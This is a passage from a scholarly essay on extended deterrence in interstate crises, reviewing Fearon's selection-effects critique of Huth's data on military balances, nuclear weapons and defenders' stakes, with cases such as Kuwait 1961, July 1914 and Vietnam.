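The largest difference in the data is between crises in which a minor power challenged a major power and all other crises. Deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises of the first kind but in only 42 per cent of the others. Fearon's chi-square, which measures how far the groups depart from what we would expect if the pairing made no difference, is 12.4, a value that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. That value fits 38 other crises rather than the 34 he prints, which would give about 10.

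Fearon argues that superior force alone does not explain why small states backed down in 18 crises, because they knew about their opponents' strength when they made their threats. Iraq, for example, already knew in July 1961 that Britain was a major power. Military strength alone would explain the retreats only if one weak challenger after another had overlooked its opponent's strength and then suddenly noticed it. If misjudgement on that scale were common, there should also be many crises in which a minor power tried to resist a major challenger and then backed down. The collection has just one crisis between a major challenger and a minor defender, Italy's with Turkey in 1911.

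Fearon reads most of the 20 as probes. Libya threatened to intervene in Chad again in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and let an earlier Libyan advance pass in 1981. Turkey threatened Syria in 1957, when Syria's ties with the Soviet Union were so new that nobody could be sure what Moscow would do for it. Iraq claimed Kuwait just after Britain had given up formal responsibility for it. In each case the challenger had reason to doubt the defender's interest but not its overall strength. One of the two failures also fits this reading, because Fearon counts North Vietnam's campaign against the South in 1964–65 among the few challenges to a nuclear power where the challenger probably expected resistance.

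A minor power may also have less to lose by probing. Fearon notes that its leaders may suffer less political damage at home for retreating from a much bigger state, and might even be applauded for having stood up to it. In the invented example, that would lower the 12 and bring in more challengers who will back off.

His reading goes further than the evidence in one respect. A challenger can know the size of the British army and still be unsure how much of it Britain can land in Kuwait, or how soon. When the troops arrive, the challenger learns about the defender's local strength as well as its resolve, and the data cannot separate the two. Fearon's account of what the challengers expected also rests on brief historical judgements about each case. Even so, the 90 per cent rate is a poor guide to whether a threat would work against a minor power that expected resistance from the start.

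### Lebow and Stein's ten cases

The same reasoning helps explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. By requiring evidence that both sides were serious, they in effect kept the cases with the most credible threats. Fearon argues that deterrence should fail most often in these cases, because they no longer include challengers who were only probing or defenders who were bluffing.

The invented challengers show how large the effect can be. With q at 0.50, nine threaten and six of them back off. If a researcher requires evidence of serious intent and counts only the three who attacked and the one who came closest to attacking, the success rate drops from 67 to 25 per cent, even though the researcher has coded every outcome correctly. We might therefore expect to find two successes in ten cases even if deterrent threats stop many less determined challengers.

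Lebow and Stein's psychological explanation predicts failure in the same crises. They think a strong motive makes leaders ignore a counterthreat, while Fearon thinks it makes them accept a risk they have already considered. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what leaders expected before they made their threats, and there are unusually good records of this from the crisis of July 1914.

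Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so they found Serbia's mobilization credible but learned nothing new from it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that a local war and a continental war with Russia were about equally likely, and that British entry was possible but less likely. When Russia began to mobilize, he quickly concluded that it would fight, and began trying to make Russia look like the aggressor. British signals were less convincing, and German leaders still hoped for British neutrality in August. But a British warning that reached Berlin on the night of 29 July led Bethmann to cable Vienna twice urging restraint. The British threat seems to have moved him more than the Russian one, although it was less expected and less credible. His effort came too late, and he dropped it when he heard of further Russian preparations.

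Fearon compares this with Germany's use of gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela in 1902–03. German diplomats had checked with Washington beforehand and expected no opposition. The United States then assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still argue over whether President Theodore Roosevelt really threatened war. The doubtful American threat thus worked better than the clear Russian one, which fits the selection argument because Germany had expected little resistance.

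Bethmann's estimate suggests that he had not simply ignored the danger from Russia. But Fearon calls the case evidence supportive rather than decisive. The argument about Britain depends on what an earlier and firmer warning would have done. It also treats the British and Russian decisions as separate, although German leaders could reasonably have thought Russia's decision might depend partly on Britain's.

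### How well the argument holds up

Trade fits Fearon's argument worst. Defenders who traded heavily with a protégé were more likely to fight for it, so challengers should have taken this into account and trade should be associated with deterrence failing. In the simple comparison, trade makes almost no difference, and in Fearon's fuller equation it is associated with success (coefficient 0.98, standard error 0.45). Fearon accepts that, unless the result is an accident, it suggests that challengers were overlooking useful information. But he doubts that such a crude measure would detect this mistake, since governments know far more about a particular defender than its trade figures. His doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to alliances and contiguity, where the results support him.

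Signorino and Tarar's results for alliances are more favourable to Fearon. In their model, an alliance raises the defender's value for war, as expected, but it also raises the challenger's. An alliance against a state seems unlikely to make that state keener to fight, so it is more plausible that only states already keen to fight challenged allied protégés. Signorino and Tarar also consider the opposite kind of selection, in which challengers target protégés whose allies they expect to desert them. They reject it because allied defenders were more likely to fight, which would mean that the challengers were repeatedly mistaken. But their model begins after both sides have made their threats, so it can show signs of selection but can't measure how much there was.

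A direct test needs data on the quarrels that never became crises. Miller recounts in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* that researchers began using the Heckman selection model in the late 1990s to study together whether a confrontation begins and how it develops. The model has an equation for each stage and allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. If hidden determination makes a state more likely both to threaten and to attack, that correlation should reflect it. In *Conflict Emergence and Escalation in Interactive International Dyads*, Kinsella and Russett used a model that allows for selection to compare the causes of first hostility with those of militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1951 to 1992.

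These models do not settle the matter, partly because they work best when they include a factor that affects whether a crisis begins but not how it ends. If Fearon is right, such a factor is hard to find, since anything a challenger knows beforehand can affect both. Without one, the results depend heavily on assumptions about unmeasured influences. *Tipping Points* (2022) finds that domestic politics explains well why some disputes become crises, but a leader's position at home probably also affects the decision to back down.

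The results also depend on how researchers define the outcome. Braithwaite and Lemke, in *Unpacking escalation* (2011), found that territory had a consistent influence on escalation however they measured it, but few other relationships held up across different measures. Researchers often define escalation as the use of force or a certain number of deaths, which is not the same as the failure of a deterrent threat.

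Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* addresses the question more directly, with hypotheses about power and alliances designed to allow for beliefs that researchers cannot observe. In her data on major-power confrontations, more powerful states were less likely to give way, as she expected given selection effects, and alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. But every case still begins with a deterrent threat, and the data include no states that chose not to mount a challenge.

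In *Challenges to Inference in the Study of Crisis Bargaining*, Arena and Joyce simulate data from a model in which a threatened state can generally prevent war by arming. In these data, most pairs of states are not bargaining over anything, and the researcher cannot see which ones are. The simulation shows how hard it can be to recover an effect from crisis data even when we know the effect exists. More cases alone would not solve this problem, though 58 are certainly too few to measure the size of a selection effect.

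### Reading a coefficient from a sample of crises

The practical rule is to ask when the challenger could have learned the fact that the coefficient describes.

If the challenger knew a fact before making the threat, the coefficient for that fact describes how deterrence fared among challengers who knew it and threatened anyway. The coefficient can help forecast the outcome of a crisis that has already begun, but it cannot show whether a government should bring about that fact, because the data leave out every challenge the fact prevented. For example, a negative coefficient for alliances is a reason to worry once somebody has threatened an ally, but it doesn't show that a government should avoid alliances.

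A coefficient near zero needs the same care. Duck of Minerva, a blog by political scientists, discusses a dispute over data in which conventional military strength appeared to make no difference to whether compellent threats worked. One side thought the data must be flawed. The other argued that bargaining models predict this result, and the blog largely supports this view. For example, a strong state can demand more, and larger demands are refused more often, so strength can matter a great deal without raising the success rate.

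If the challenger learned the fact only during the crisis, the coefficient comes closer to measuring the effect of what the defender did. But defenders also choose their responses. A reluctant government is more likely to send troops when it expects the challenger to back off, so some of the success that follows would have come without the troops.

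## Measuring the military balance at the point of attack

Before making a threat, a challenger can look up the size of its opponent's army but not how many soldiers the opponent will send to the border the following week. Measuring the forces at the scene is therefore a good way to test how much facts revealed during a crisis affect its outcome. These forces are also one of the few factors in the outcome that a defender can change within days.

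### Three ratios

Huth measured the balance in three ways, each a ratio of the defender's and protégé's forces to the challenger's. A ratio above 1 favours the defender. Signorino and Tarar, who reuse the data, give the definitions.

| Balance | What it counts | When those forces would matter | Known before the challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Ground troops in forward positions, deployable at once to the scene | The first days of an attack | No |
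| Short-term | Standing ground and air forces and the first class of trained reserves | The following weeks and months | Yes |
| Long-term | Total military, industrial and demographic capacity | A long war | Yes |

Huth measured the immediate balance just before fighting began or one side backed off, so it includes any troops the defender sent in response to the challenge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protégé has 8,000 soldiers on its border, the defender has 2,000 nearby, and the challenger has 20,000. The immediate balance is 10,000/20,000, or 0.5. If the defender then sends another 30,000, the immediate balance rises to 2. The other two ratios stay the same, because those troops already belonged to the defender's army.

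To measure the long-term balance, Huth multiplied each state's share of the world's military personnel and spending by the sum of its shares of steel production, industrial fuel consumption, urban population and total population. A state twice as large as its rival on every measure therefore scores four times as high.

The immediate balance is also crude, because it counts all soldiers as equal and leaves out ships and aircraft. In Kuwait, it would miss the naval and air support that Britain promised its brigade. Huth and Russett admitted a related fault in their 1984 study, whose measure of military strength underrated Israel.

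### Why Huth expected local forces to matter most

Following the political scientist John Mearsheimer, Huth supposed that a challenger planning an attack chooses between seizing a limited piece of territory, trying to win quickly through a rapid offensive (a blitzkrieg), and fighting a war of attrition. Military leaders strongly wish to avoid attrition, so a challenger is most likely to attack when it expects to win quickly and with few losses.

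The immediate and short-term balances show whether a quick victory is possible. The long-term balance would matter mainly if the quick attack failed and the war continued. Huth therefore predicted that the two shorter-term measures would have more effect on whether deterrence succeeded. Local forces deter mainly by lowering the value the challenger expects from war.

Fearon agrees that a favourable immediate balance should help deterrence, but thinks it also makes the threat more credible, because sending troops shows resolve as well as strength.

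### The findings of 1984 and 1988

When Huth and Russett began, most statistical work gave little weight to the military balance. Russett's 1963 study had found that neither conventional nor strategic superiority mattered. Their joint 1984 study of 54 cases, however, found that deterrence succeeded more often when the local balance favoured the defender. Success had no systematic association with the overall strategic balance or nuclear weapons.

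The measures of strength were correlated, since states that are strong on one tend to be strong on others. But the local measure remained significant when Huth and Russett added the rest, and it was by far the strongest predictor when they tried each of their four measures alone.

In the larger collection of 58 crises, Huth found that a defender's ability to deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory improved the chances of deterrence. As he had predicted, the immediate and short-term balances both had significant positive effects, while the long-term balance had an effect indistinguishable from zero.

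### From the coefficient to a probability

Fearon's re-estimate of Huth's equation lets us translate these findings into probabilities. Leaving out the terms for nuclear weapons and bargaining, which we can set to zero, the equation is

score = −3.78 + 1.28 × immediate balance + 1.76 × short-term balance

If the short-term balance is 1, the score is −2.02 + 1.28 × immediate balance, which the logit formula converts into a probability. An immediate balance of 0.5 gives a score of −1.38 and a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.38), or about 0.20. An immediate balance of 2 gives a score of 0.54 and a probability of about 0.63.

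| Immediate balance | Score | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defending troops at the scene) | −2.02 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.74 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.82 | 86% |

These chances are low for evenly matched forces because the zeros describe a defender that neither matched the challenger's military moves in kind nor took a firm but flexible approach to negotiation. The table is more useful for seeing the effect of reinforcements than for forecasting a particular crisis.

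The size of that effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.05 to 2.51. If we hold the starting chance at 20 per cent, increasing the balance from 0.5 to 2 could raise that chance to anywhere from 21 to 92 per cent. Even this range is too narrow, because the starting chance is also an estimate.

The short-term balance seems at least as important as the immediate balance. With the immediate balance at 1, raising the short-term balance from 0.5 to 2 raises the estimated chance that deterrence succeeds from about 17 to 73 per cent. The coefficient on the short-term balance has a standard error of 0.80 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 3.33. This result is less useful to a government already in a crisis, because it can only mobilize forces it already has.

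Using a plain ratio also assumes, oddly, that an advantage matters more than an equivalent disadvantage. Moving from equal forces to a two-to-one advantage adds 1.28 to the score, but moving to a two-to-one disadvantage subtracts only 0.64. The score therefore differs little between a defender who is outnumbered two to one and one who has no troops there.

### How firm the result is

The coefficient shrinks when Fearon changes the other variables in the equation. For each version of the equation, the table shows the factor by which the odds of success change when the immediate balance rises from 0.5 to 2.

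| Other main variables in the equation | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term balance, nuclear weapons, bargaining | 1.28 (0.63) | 6.8 | 1.1 to 43 |
| Short-term balance, bargaining, fuller record of past crises | 1.08 (0.54) | 5.1 | 1.0 to 25 |
| Minor challenger against major defender, bargaining, any past crisis | 0.86 (0.48) | 3.6 | 0.9 to 15 |
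| The same, with alliance, contiguity, trade and arms transfers | 0.61 (0.76) | 2.5 | 0.3 to 23 |

All four estimates have the same sign, but the last two are not significant at the 5 per cent level. In both, Fearon replaced the short-term balance with a variable for crises in which a minor power challenged a major one. Some of the apparent effect of local troops may therefore have come from the kind of states involved.

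The short-term balance is even more closely tied to the pairing of a minor challenger with a major defender. It was above average in 15 of the 20 crises with that pairing, but in only 4 of the other 38. Deterrence succeeded in 16 (84 per cent) of the 19 crises with an above-average balance, and in 46 per cent of the rest. Fearon therefore interprets the short-term balance as largely a marker of probes by weak states. This interpretation fits most of the cases, but not the American advance towards China's border in 1950, when China's threat failed even though it had the advantage in forces it could mobilize.

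The evidence for the immediate balance is even weaker for crises after 1945. Across those 24 crises, its simple correlation with success is 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the short-term balance. Other influences could be hiding a real effect, but such a small correlation means that the finding rests heavily on older crises.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the challenger decides how many of its own troops to count against the defender's in the ratio. A government that means to attack masses its troops first, which lowers the immediate balance, while one that is bluffing may send fewer, which raises it. A high ratio could therefore be associated with successful deterrence partly because the challenger never intended to attack, and controlling for the defender's alliances or bargaining would not remove this bias. The balance would still be useful for forecasting, but its coefficient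 would exaggerate the effect of reinforcements.

Signorino and Tarar model both governments' choices and find more support for the importance of local forces. In their estimates, immediate and short-term balances that are better for the defender make the challenger value war less and the defender readier to fight. Unexpectedly, challengers valued war more when the defender had greater long-term capacity.

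Signorino and Tarar suggest that such challengers may have wanted to fight before the defender turned its potential into an army, as some German officials argued about Russia before 1914. They also say that selection could explain the result. Their model correctly classifies 93 per cent of the outcomes, but it estimates 21 coefficients, counting constants, from only 58 crises. A model with so many coefficients for so few cases can fit its data very well and still predict new crises poorly.

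### Nuclear weapons

Huth originally expected a defender's nuclear weapons to make no difference to whether deterrence succeeded. He reasoned that the political, military and ethical objections to using them against a non-nuclear state on a protégé's behalf were so serious that the challenger would not believe the threat. The statistically insignificant result in 1988 seemed to support this. In 1990, however, Huth allowed the effect of nuclear weapons to depend on other conditions and found that they significantly improved the chances of success. He suggested that psychological biases lead challengers to take nuclear threats more seriously than they should.

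Deterrence succeeded in 12 of 15 postwar crises in which the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of the 9 others. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred samples. But Fearon finds at most two crises, Berlin in 1948 and Quemoy-Matsu in 1954–55, in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to back off.

He again attributes this to selection, arguing that most challenges to nuclear powers were probes over distant interests. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine non-nuclear defenders. In at least six of those nine cases, the challenger seems to have expected resistance from the start.

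The border comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States and Britain account for 11 of the 15 nuclear cases and have few neighbours to protect. Another, simpler possibility is that nuclear weapons are a proxy for major-power status. Fearon's lists of cases allow a rough check.

| Group of crises | Successes with a nuclear defender | Successes with a non-nuclear defender |
|---|---|---|
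| Before 1946, minor challenger and major defender | No cases | 11 of 11 |
| After 1945, minor challenger and major defender | 7 of 9 | No cases |
| After 1945, major challenger and major defender | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| After 1945, minor defender | No cases | 1 of 7 |

Seven of the nine non-nuclear defenders were minor powers such as Portugal and Greece, and they account for six of the seven failures. Major powers deterred minor ones slightly more often before nuclear weapons existed than afterwards. Only the third row compares major powers with and without nuclear weapons against similar challengers, and it has just eight cases. Signorino and Tarar find that nuclear weapons lower the challenger's value for war and raise the defender's, but their model doesn't separate major from minor powers.

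Berlin in 1948 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons even in a single case. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) describes Western forces in and around the city as outnumbered by roughly 15 to 1. The Soviet Union did not attack, but it seems to have had no plans to, partly because it did not want a war so soon after 1945 and partly because only the United States had deliverable nuclear weapons. The local balance can't explain that outcome, and if no attack was planned, we can't clearly credit the airlift or the American bombers sent to Britain with deterring one.

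### Which kinds of force deter

Huth's ratios are of little help in deciding whether a defender should send tanks, aircraft or ships. Frederick and Watts examined this question in a two-part RAND study for the US Army.

In the first part, on general deterrence, the researchers compared pairs of states that could realistically fight each other, year by year over about six decades, to see whether disputes were rarer when American forces had been in or near the threatened state the year before. They left out forces already engaged in combat and gave less weight to troops farther away.

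Heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, had the clearest association with peace. In a typical year, a pair of states had about a 3 per cent chance of a dispute involving the use of force, and about half that chance with the equivalent of 100,000 heavy troops nearby. Air and naval forces had no consistent effect. Frederick and colleagues point out that these forces move so often that their location a year earlier may reveal little. They also acknowledge that the results for heavy forces depend strongly on Cold War Europe, where the United States had many other ways of showing its commitment.

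The second part is closer to immediate deterrence. In 21 of 259 international crises since the Second World War, the United States sent extra forces to support a threatened state before any serious fighting. The next table gives the share that escalated to major clashes or war. Some crises appear in more than one row because the United States sent several types of force.

| Forces sent during the crisis | Crises that escalated | Share |
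|---|---|---|
| Naval | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Land-based air | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Ground combat | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| All 259 crises, with or without a deployment | 166 of 259 | 64% |

The differences are statistically significant in simple tests, but four ground deployments are far too few to support a general rule. They include deployments during the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, when both superpowers had other strong reasons to avoid a war. The United States may also have kept its troops out of the most dangerous crises, which would make the deployments look more effective than they were. The researchers note that the opposite bias is also possible, if the United States sent troops only when an opponent was hard to deter.

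Iraqi records from 1994 offer some evidence of how ground forces deter. After Iraqi forces moved towards Kuwait, the United States rushed troops to the Gulf. Saddam Hussein's government seems to have feared these troops more than air strikes, because only a ground force could remove it from power.

Settlements were no better where there were fewer battles. States that received American ground forces got a satisfactory outcome in two of four crises, compared with about 65 per cent of crises without such forces, and none of the differences by type of force was statistically significant. Some deployments that kept the peace might therefore not count as deterrence successes under Huth and Russett's rule on concessions.

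Research from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, seems to contradict the first part of the RAND study. According to Breaking Defense (2020), it found that forces already in the region had no effect on whether American coercion worked, but that moving in carrier groups, amphibious units, ground troops or land-based aircraft during the crisis made success more likely. The selection argument can explain much of this difference, because challengers who go ahead have already taken permanent forces into account but not new arrivals.

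Studies disagree more sharply about air power. Post's *Flying to Fail* (2019) examined 210 attempts at compellence and found that threats backed by air movements were less likely to succeed than those backed by land or naval ones. Aircraft are a weaker sign of resolve because they cost less to send, commit leaders less politically, put fewer people at risk and do less to shift the balance of power. But Post's earlier master's thesis had found the different kinds of military demonstration equally effective, so the result may depend on how researchers classify the cases. The 2019 finding also doesn't directly contradict the good record of air deployments in the RAND data, because it concerns making a target comply, which is harder than keeping a crisis from turning violent.

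Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* finds that mobilizing forces makes compellent threats more effective, probably by changing the local balance rather than by making it politically damaging to back down. That favours Huth's emphasis on the battlefield over explanations based on audience costs. The two explanations are hard to separate, however. Slantchev's *Military coercion in interstate crises* (2005) points out that a government has to pay for a mobilization whatever happens and also improves its chances in a war by mobilizing. In his model a government can still bluff by mobilizing, so even expensive troop movements do not prove resolve.

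Ground troops have the best record of deterring attacks, but they are the slowest forces to arrive. Frederick and colleagues found that the United States could usually send them in a crisis only where it already had bases and supplies. Such deployments are of limited use against a capable attacker who strikes with little or no warning, and they are better suited to holding a position than to retaking one.

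### Whether reinforcements provoke an attack

Sending troops could also lead a challenger to strike first because it sees them as preparation for an attack, especially if its leaders are under stress and have little time. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* reports that earlier research broadly supports the value of forward forces in a crisis but has reached conflicting results on their effect on general deterrence.

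Sending reinforcements during a crisis probably doesn't usually provoke an attack. If it did, the 21 crises with deployments should have turned violent more often than the others. By the researchers' list of cases, seven of the 21 did, or a third, compared with about two-thirds of the crises without a deployment. Reinforcements could still provoke an attack in a particular crisis, and the selection of cases could hide some provocation.

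The evidence for provocation is stronger for minor disputes in peacetime. Frederick and colleagues found more low-level incidents where light American ground forces were stationed inside the threatened state. But nearly all of this result comes from Japan, which has hosted such forces since 1945 and has had frequent disputes with North Korea and with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Threatened states that hosted heavy forces also had somewhat more minor incidents, but fewer serious ones. The United States stations troops where trouble is likely, so the existing danger may explain part of the association.

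The forces' capabilities also seem to matter. Air-defence units, which pose little threat of invasion, were associated with fewer low-level disputes whether they were in the threatened state or nearby. Nearby fighter aircraft were associated with fewer minor disputes but a larger number of serious ones, although the results varied with the statistical model. RAND researchers likewise concluded, in separate work on hostile acts short of armed conflict, that the effect of forward forces depends on their proximity, continuity and capability.

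A defender therefore has reason to prefer forces that can block an attack but not launch one. Ground troops are hard to separate this way, since an armoured brigade that can stop an invasion can usually also cross the border. The immediate balance counts soldiers equally whether or not they could invade, so a government can't use it to judge whether the challenger will see the troops that raise the ratio from 0.5 to 2 as a defence or as an invasion force.

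## Gauging what the defender has at stake

Counting forces helps predict how a war would go, but not whether the defender would think its protégé worth fighting for. That depends on what the defender would lose by giving way, which is harder to measure than military strength. Researchers have tried to measure it using trade, arms sales, colonies and geography, with conflicting results.

### Intrinsic value and public commitment

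Fearon distinguishes the issue's value to the defender, its value to the challenger, and the audience cost that the defender adds with a public show of force. In the earlier invented example, the issue was worth 40 to the defender and the audience cost was 15.

The phrase "vital interest" often blurs what something is worth to the defender with how embarrassing it would be to give up. A leader who calls a distant island vital makes it more embarrassing to give up, but the island is worth no more than before. A challenger can usually estimate the island's worth to the defender before making a threat, whereas much of the embarrassment arises only when the defender responds. Clare and Danilovic (2012), in *Reputation for Resolve, Interests, and Conflict*, make a similar distinction between "face-saving" stakes and the inherent interests in a dispute.

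The issue need not be worth the same to both sides. Huth and Russett gave the example of Western Europe in the Cold War. It was worth more to the West as a prosperous and willing ally than it would have been to the Soviet Union after a conquest that left it devastated and resentful. They also supposed that a more valuable protégé is worth more to both sides, so Moscow might have made sacrifices for Western Europe that it would never have made for Finland alone. Showing that a protégé is rich or strategically placed therefore doesn't establish which side has more at stake.

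### From trade ties to Huth's six measures

The early studies suggested that economic ties help deterrence. In 1963, Russett studied 17 crises and found that deterrence succeeded more often when the defender and protégé were economically and politically interdependent and cooperated militarily. Huth and Russett reached a similar result in 1984 with 54 cases. Domestic support may be one reason. Huth and Russett cite a 1976 study by Russett and Miroslav Nincic, in which Americans were more willing to give military help to countries that were nearby or traded more with the United States.

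In the 1984 study, however, economic ties did not predict whether the defender fought once deterrence had failed. Only an alliance and the protégé's military value did. Trade was associated with fighting in the later collection, but both studies had so few failures of deterrence that a handful of cases could account for the difference.

For his 1988 study of 58 crises, Huth chose six measures, all of them facts that governments could observe before the challenge.

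| Measure | Whose interest Huth took it to show | Expected effect on deterrence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance between defender and protégé | Defender's | Helps | Also a public commitment |
| Defender's arms transfers to protégé | Defender's | Helps | May be a substitute for sending troops |
| Defender's trade with protégé | Defender's | Helps | A small protégé can matter for reasons other than trade |
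| Border between challenger and protégé | Challenger's | Hurts | Also makes an attack easier |
| Protégé's population | Challenger's | Hurts | May raise the protégé's value to the defender too |
| Protégé's strategic raw materials | Challenger's | Hurts | The defender may want them as well |

None of the six measures had an effect that Huth could reliably distinguish from zero. Fearon objected that the last three could equally well reflect the defender's interest, and that it was unclear how Huth decided which side's interest a measure reflected. If oil makes a protégé both more attractive to the challenger and more worth defending, the two effects could cancel out.

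Huth had another explanation for the change since 1984. The new study included measures of how the defender bargained during the crisis, and he suggested that these were better signs of its interest than trade or arms sales. Suppose a defender sends troops because it has large investments in its protégé, and the troops make the challenger back off. An equation that holds the defender's response fixed will then show little effect from the investments, even though they led to the response. On this view, the six null results do not mean that interests are unimportant.

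The bargaining measures can't fully explain the null results, though. In the 58 crises, the three measures of the defender's interest are only weakly correlated with success even without controlling for any other factor. In Fearon's overloaded equation, which includes both of Huth's bargaining measures, trade and arms transfers each have a statistically significant positive coefficient. The null results therefore depend heavily on which other variables a researcher includes.

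Poor measurement is probably part of the problem. Huth and Russett admitted in 1984 that their indicators of economic and political ties were among their poorest measures of the underlying concept. They added that if the errors were random, the true effect of such ties would be larger than their estimate. But some of the errors are probably not random. Neighbours usually trade more, for instance, and troops are easier to send next door, so a trade figure may partly measure distance.

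### Danilovic's regional interests

Danilovic's *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001) found much stronger effects of the defender's interests in confrontations between major powers from 1895 to 1985. It tests two explanations of what makes threats credible. The first, which dominated Cold War strategy, is that a government makes its threats believable through tactics that raise the risk of war. The second is that credibility comes from the interests a government already has in the dispute, which limit what such tactics can achieve.

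To test the second explanation, Danilovic measured each major power's interests in the region of the dispute instead of its links with the threatened state. These interests had strong and statistically significant effects on whether extended immediate deterrence arose and how it ended.

Danilovic (2002), in *When the stakes are high*, considers regional interests alongside shifts in the global balance of power and the domestic costs that leaders face. The measure of regional interests was probably based mainly on the book's data on colonial possessions and foreign trade. Danilovic concluded that national interests, shaped by these regional stakes, limit how much the other factors matter. This conclusion still allows power to matter, and in the data set of *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, stronger states were less likely to give way.

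Several differences between the studies could explain why Danilovic found an effect and Huth did not. The first is the sample. In a third of Huth's crises, a minor power challenged a major one, and deterrence succeeded in nearly all of them, so there was little variation in those outcomes for the defender's interests to explain. Outcomes vary more when major powers confront each other, and the gap in strength between the two sides is usually smaller, so differences in interest may matter more.

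A regional measure can also capture stakes that a bilateral one misses. West Berlin accounted for a negligible share of American trade in 1948, so measuring trade with the protégé would make the American stake in the blockade look trivial, even though the United States had a great deal to lose in Western Europe.

The way researchers record outcomes may also affect whether stakes appear to matter. In a hypothetical 100 crises where the defender has little at stake, the challenger backs off in 50, the defender gives way in 40 and the two sides fight in 10. In another 100 where the defender has much at stake, the challenger again backs off in 50, but the defender gives way in only 15 and the sides fight in 35. A researcher who records only success or failure will find a 50 per cent success rate in both groups and conclude that stakes make no difference, while one who also records whether the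 defender gave way or fought will find a large effect. Trade shows roughly this pattern in Huth's 58 crises.

Danilovic's result is therefore good evidence that interests affect how major powers behave in a crisis, but weaker evidence that a defender with large interests will avoid a war. It may also apply less well today, because colonies were a reasonable sign of a great power's interests in 1905 but don't help estimate the American stake in Taiwan.

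### Does the side with more at stake prevail?

Some strategists go further and argue that the balance of interests decides crises. According to Quackenbush's *Deterrence theory* (2010), Schelling held that credibility depends on which side has more at stake and which will take greater risks to protect it. If war would be a disaster for both sides, neither will start one deliberately, but each can let the risk of war grow. The side that would lose more by conceding should tolerate more risk, so the other should give way first.

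This argument relies on the risk of a war that nobody chose. Quackenbush doubts that threats based on this risk are credible, because the First World War, the usual example of an accidental war, resulted from conscious decisions. That removes the best-known example, but it does not show that crises never get out of control.

Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* sets out an alternative developed with Marc Kilgour. In this theory, a threat is credible if the state making it would rather fight than back down. Each government compares its own options, so a defender's threat is credible if the issue is worth a war to the defender, even if it is worth more to the challenger.

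A little algebra shows the difference. Let V be the issue's value to the defender, π its chance of winning a war, c the cost of fighting and r the audience cost of backing down. Conceding after a public commitment loses V + r. Fighting loses V with probability 1 − π, and costs c in any case. The defender therefore fights if

πV + r > c

The table uses invented figures. War reduces each side's payoff by 30, and the weaker defender has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The challenger knows what the defender would do and can back off without penalty.

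| Value to defender (V) | Value to challenger | Audience cost (r) | πV + r | Defender's response to an attack | Challenger's payoff from attacking | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Fights | −6 | Holds off |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Fights | 6 | Attacks |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 20 | Gives way | 40 | Attacks |
| 50 | 40 | 15 | 35 | Fights | −6 | Holds off |

The defender cares more than the challenger in every row, but deterrence works in only two. In the second row, the defender's threat is fully credible, but deterrence fails because the challenger prefers a war to the status quo. In the third, the defender doesn't care enough to fight. A public commitment makes it willing to fight in the fourth row. A fairly small commitment is enough, because the defender incurs the whole audience cost if it backs down but has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the issue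 if it fights.

Zagare complains that most empirical studies focus on the defender's threat and neglect how satisfied the challenger is with the status quo. A challenger that finds its present position intolerable may attack even if the prize is modest. In one of Zagare's other examples, deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight, because the challenger would not fight either and knows it would have to back down if the defender resisted.

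### Two threats over Vietnam

The Vietnam War is a test case in which the weaker side had more at stake. In 1964–65 the United States tried to deter North Vietnam from attacking the South and failed, despite having nuclear weapons and a large advantage in forces it could mobilize. In the same months, by Huth and Russett's coding, China deterred the United States from attacking North Vietnam, even though Fearon lists China as a non-nuclear defender and its short-term balance was not above the average for the 58 crises.

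The balance of interests predicts both results, and an observer could have judged the stakes beforehand. North Vietnam's leaders had long sought to rule a united country, while the United States was defending a small state across the Pacific. China shared a border with North Vietnam and had gone to war in 1950 when American forces approached its border with Korea.

The first result nevertheless fits Zagare's account better than the simple argument about interests. The United States did carry out its threat, and fought for years. North Vietnam had probably expected resistance, as Fearon noted, and seems to have preferred war to a divided country, as in the second row of the table. A more credible American threat might therefore not have stopped it. The difference in stakes does more to explain why the United States eventually left, although guerrilla tactics and Soviet and Chinese aid also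 made American strength less useful.

China's success is less clear. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam heavily from 1965, so deterrence worked only if China's aim was to prevent a ground invasion, and the United States had other reasons not to invade. A large stake also deters only if the challenger recognises it. In 1950 China had at least as much at stake in North Korea, but American leaders discounted its warnings and their forces kept advancing. By 1965 they had fought China once and took the danger more seriously.

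A single case like this can also affect the statistics. Huth and Russett noted in 1984 that dropping Vietnam from their data would markedly raise the estimated chance of success for defenders with a large military advantage.

### Judging stakes before the outcome is known

Estimates of what each side has at stake can help predict the outcome of a crisis only if they aren't inferred from that outcome. If analysts conclude that North Vietnam cared more because it won, for example, the same reasoning would let the balance of interests explain any result. They can avoid this by using only evidence that existed before the challenge, and by recording their estimate before comparing the crisis with past cases. The questions below separate the different kinds of stake, using Kuwait in June 1961 as an example.

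| Question | Evidence to look for | Kuwait, June 1961 |
|---|---|---|
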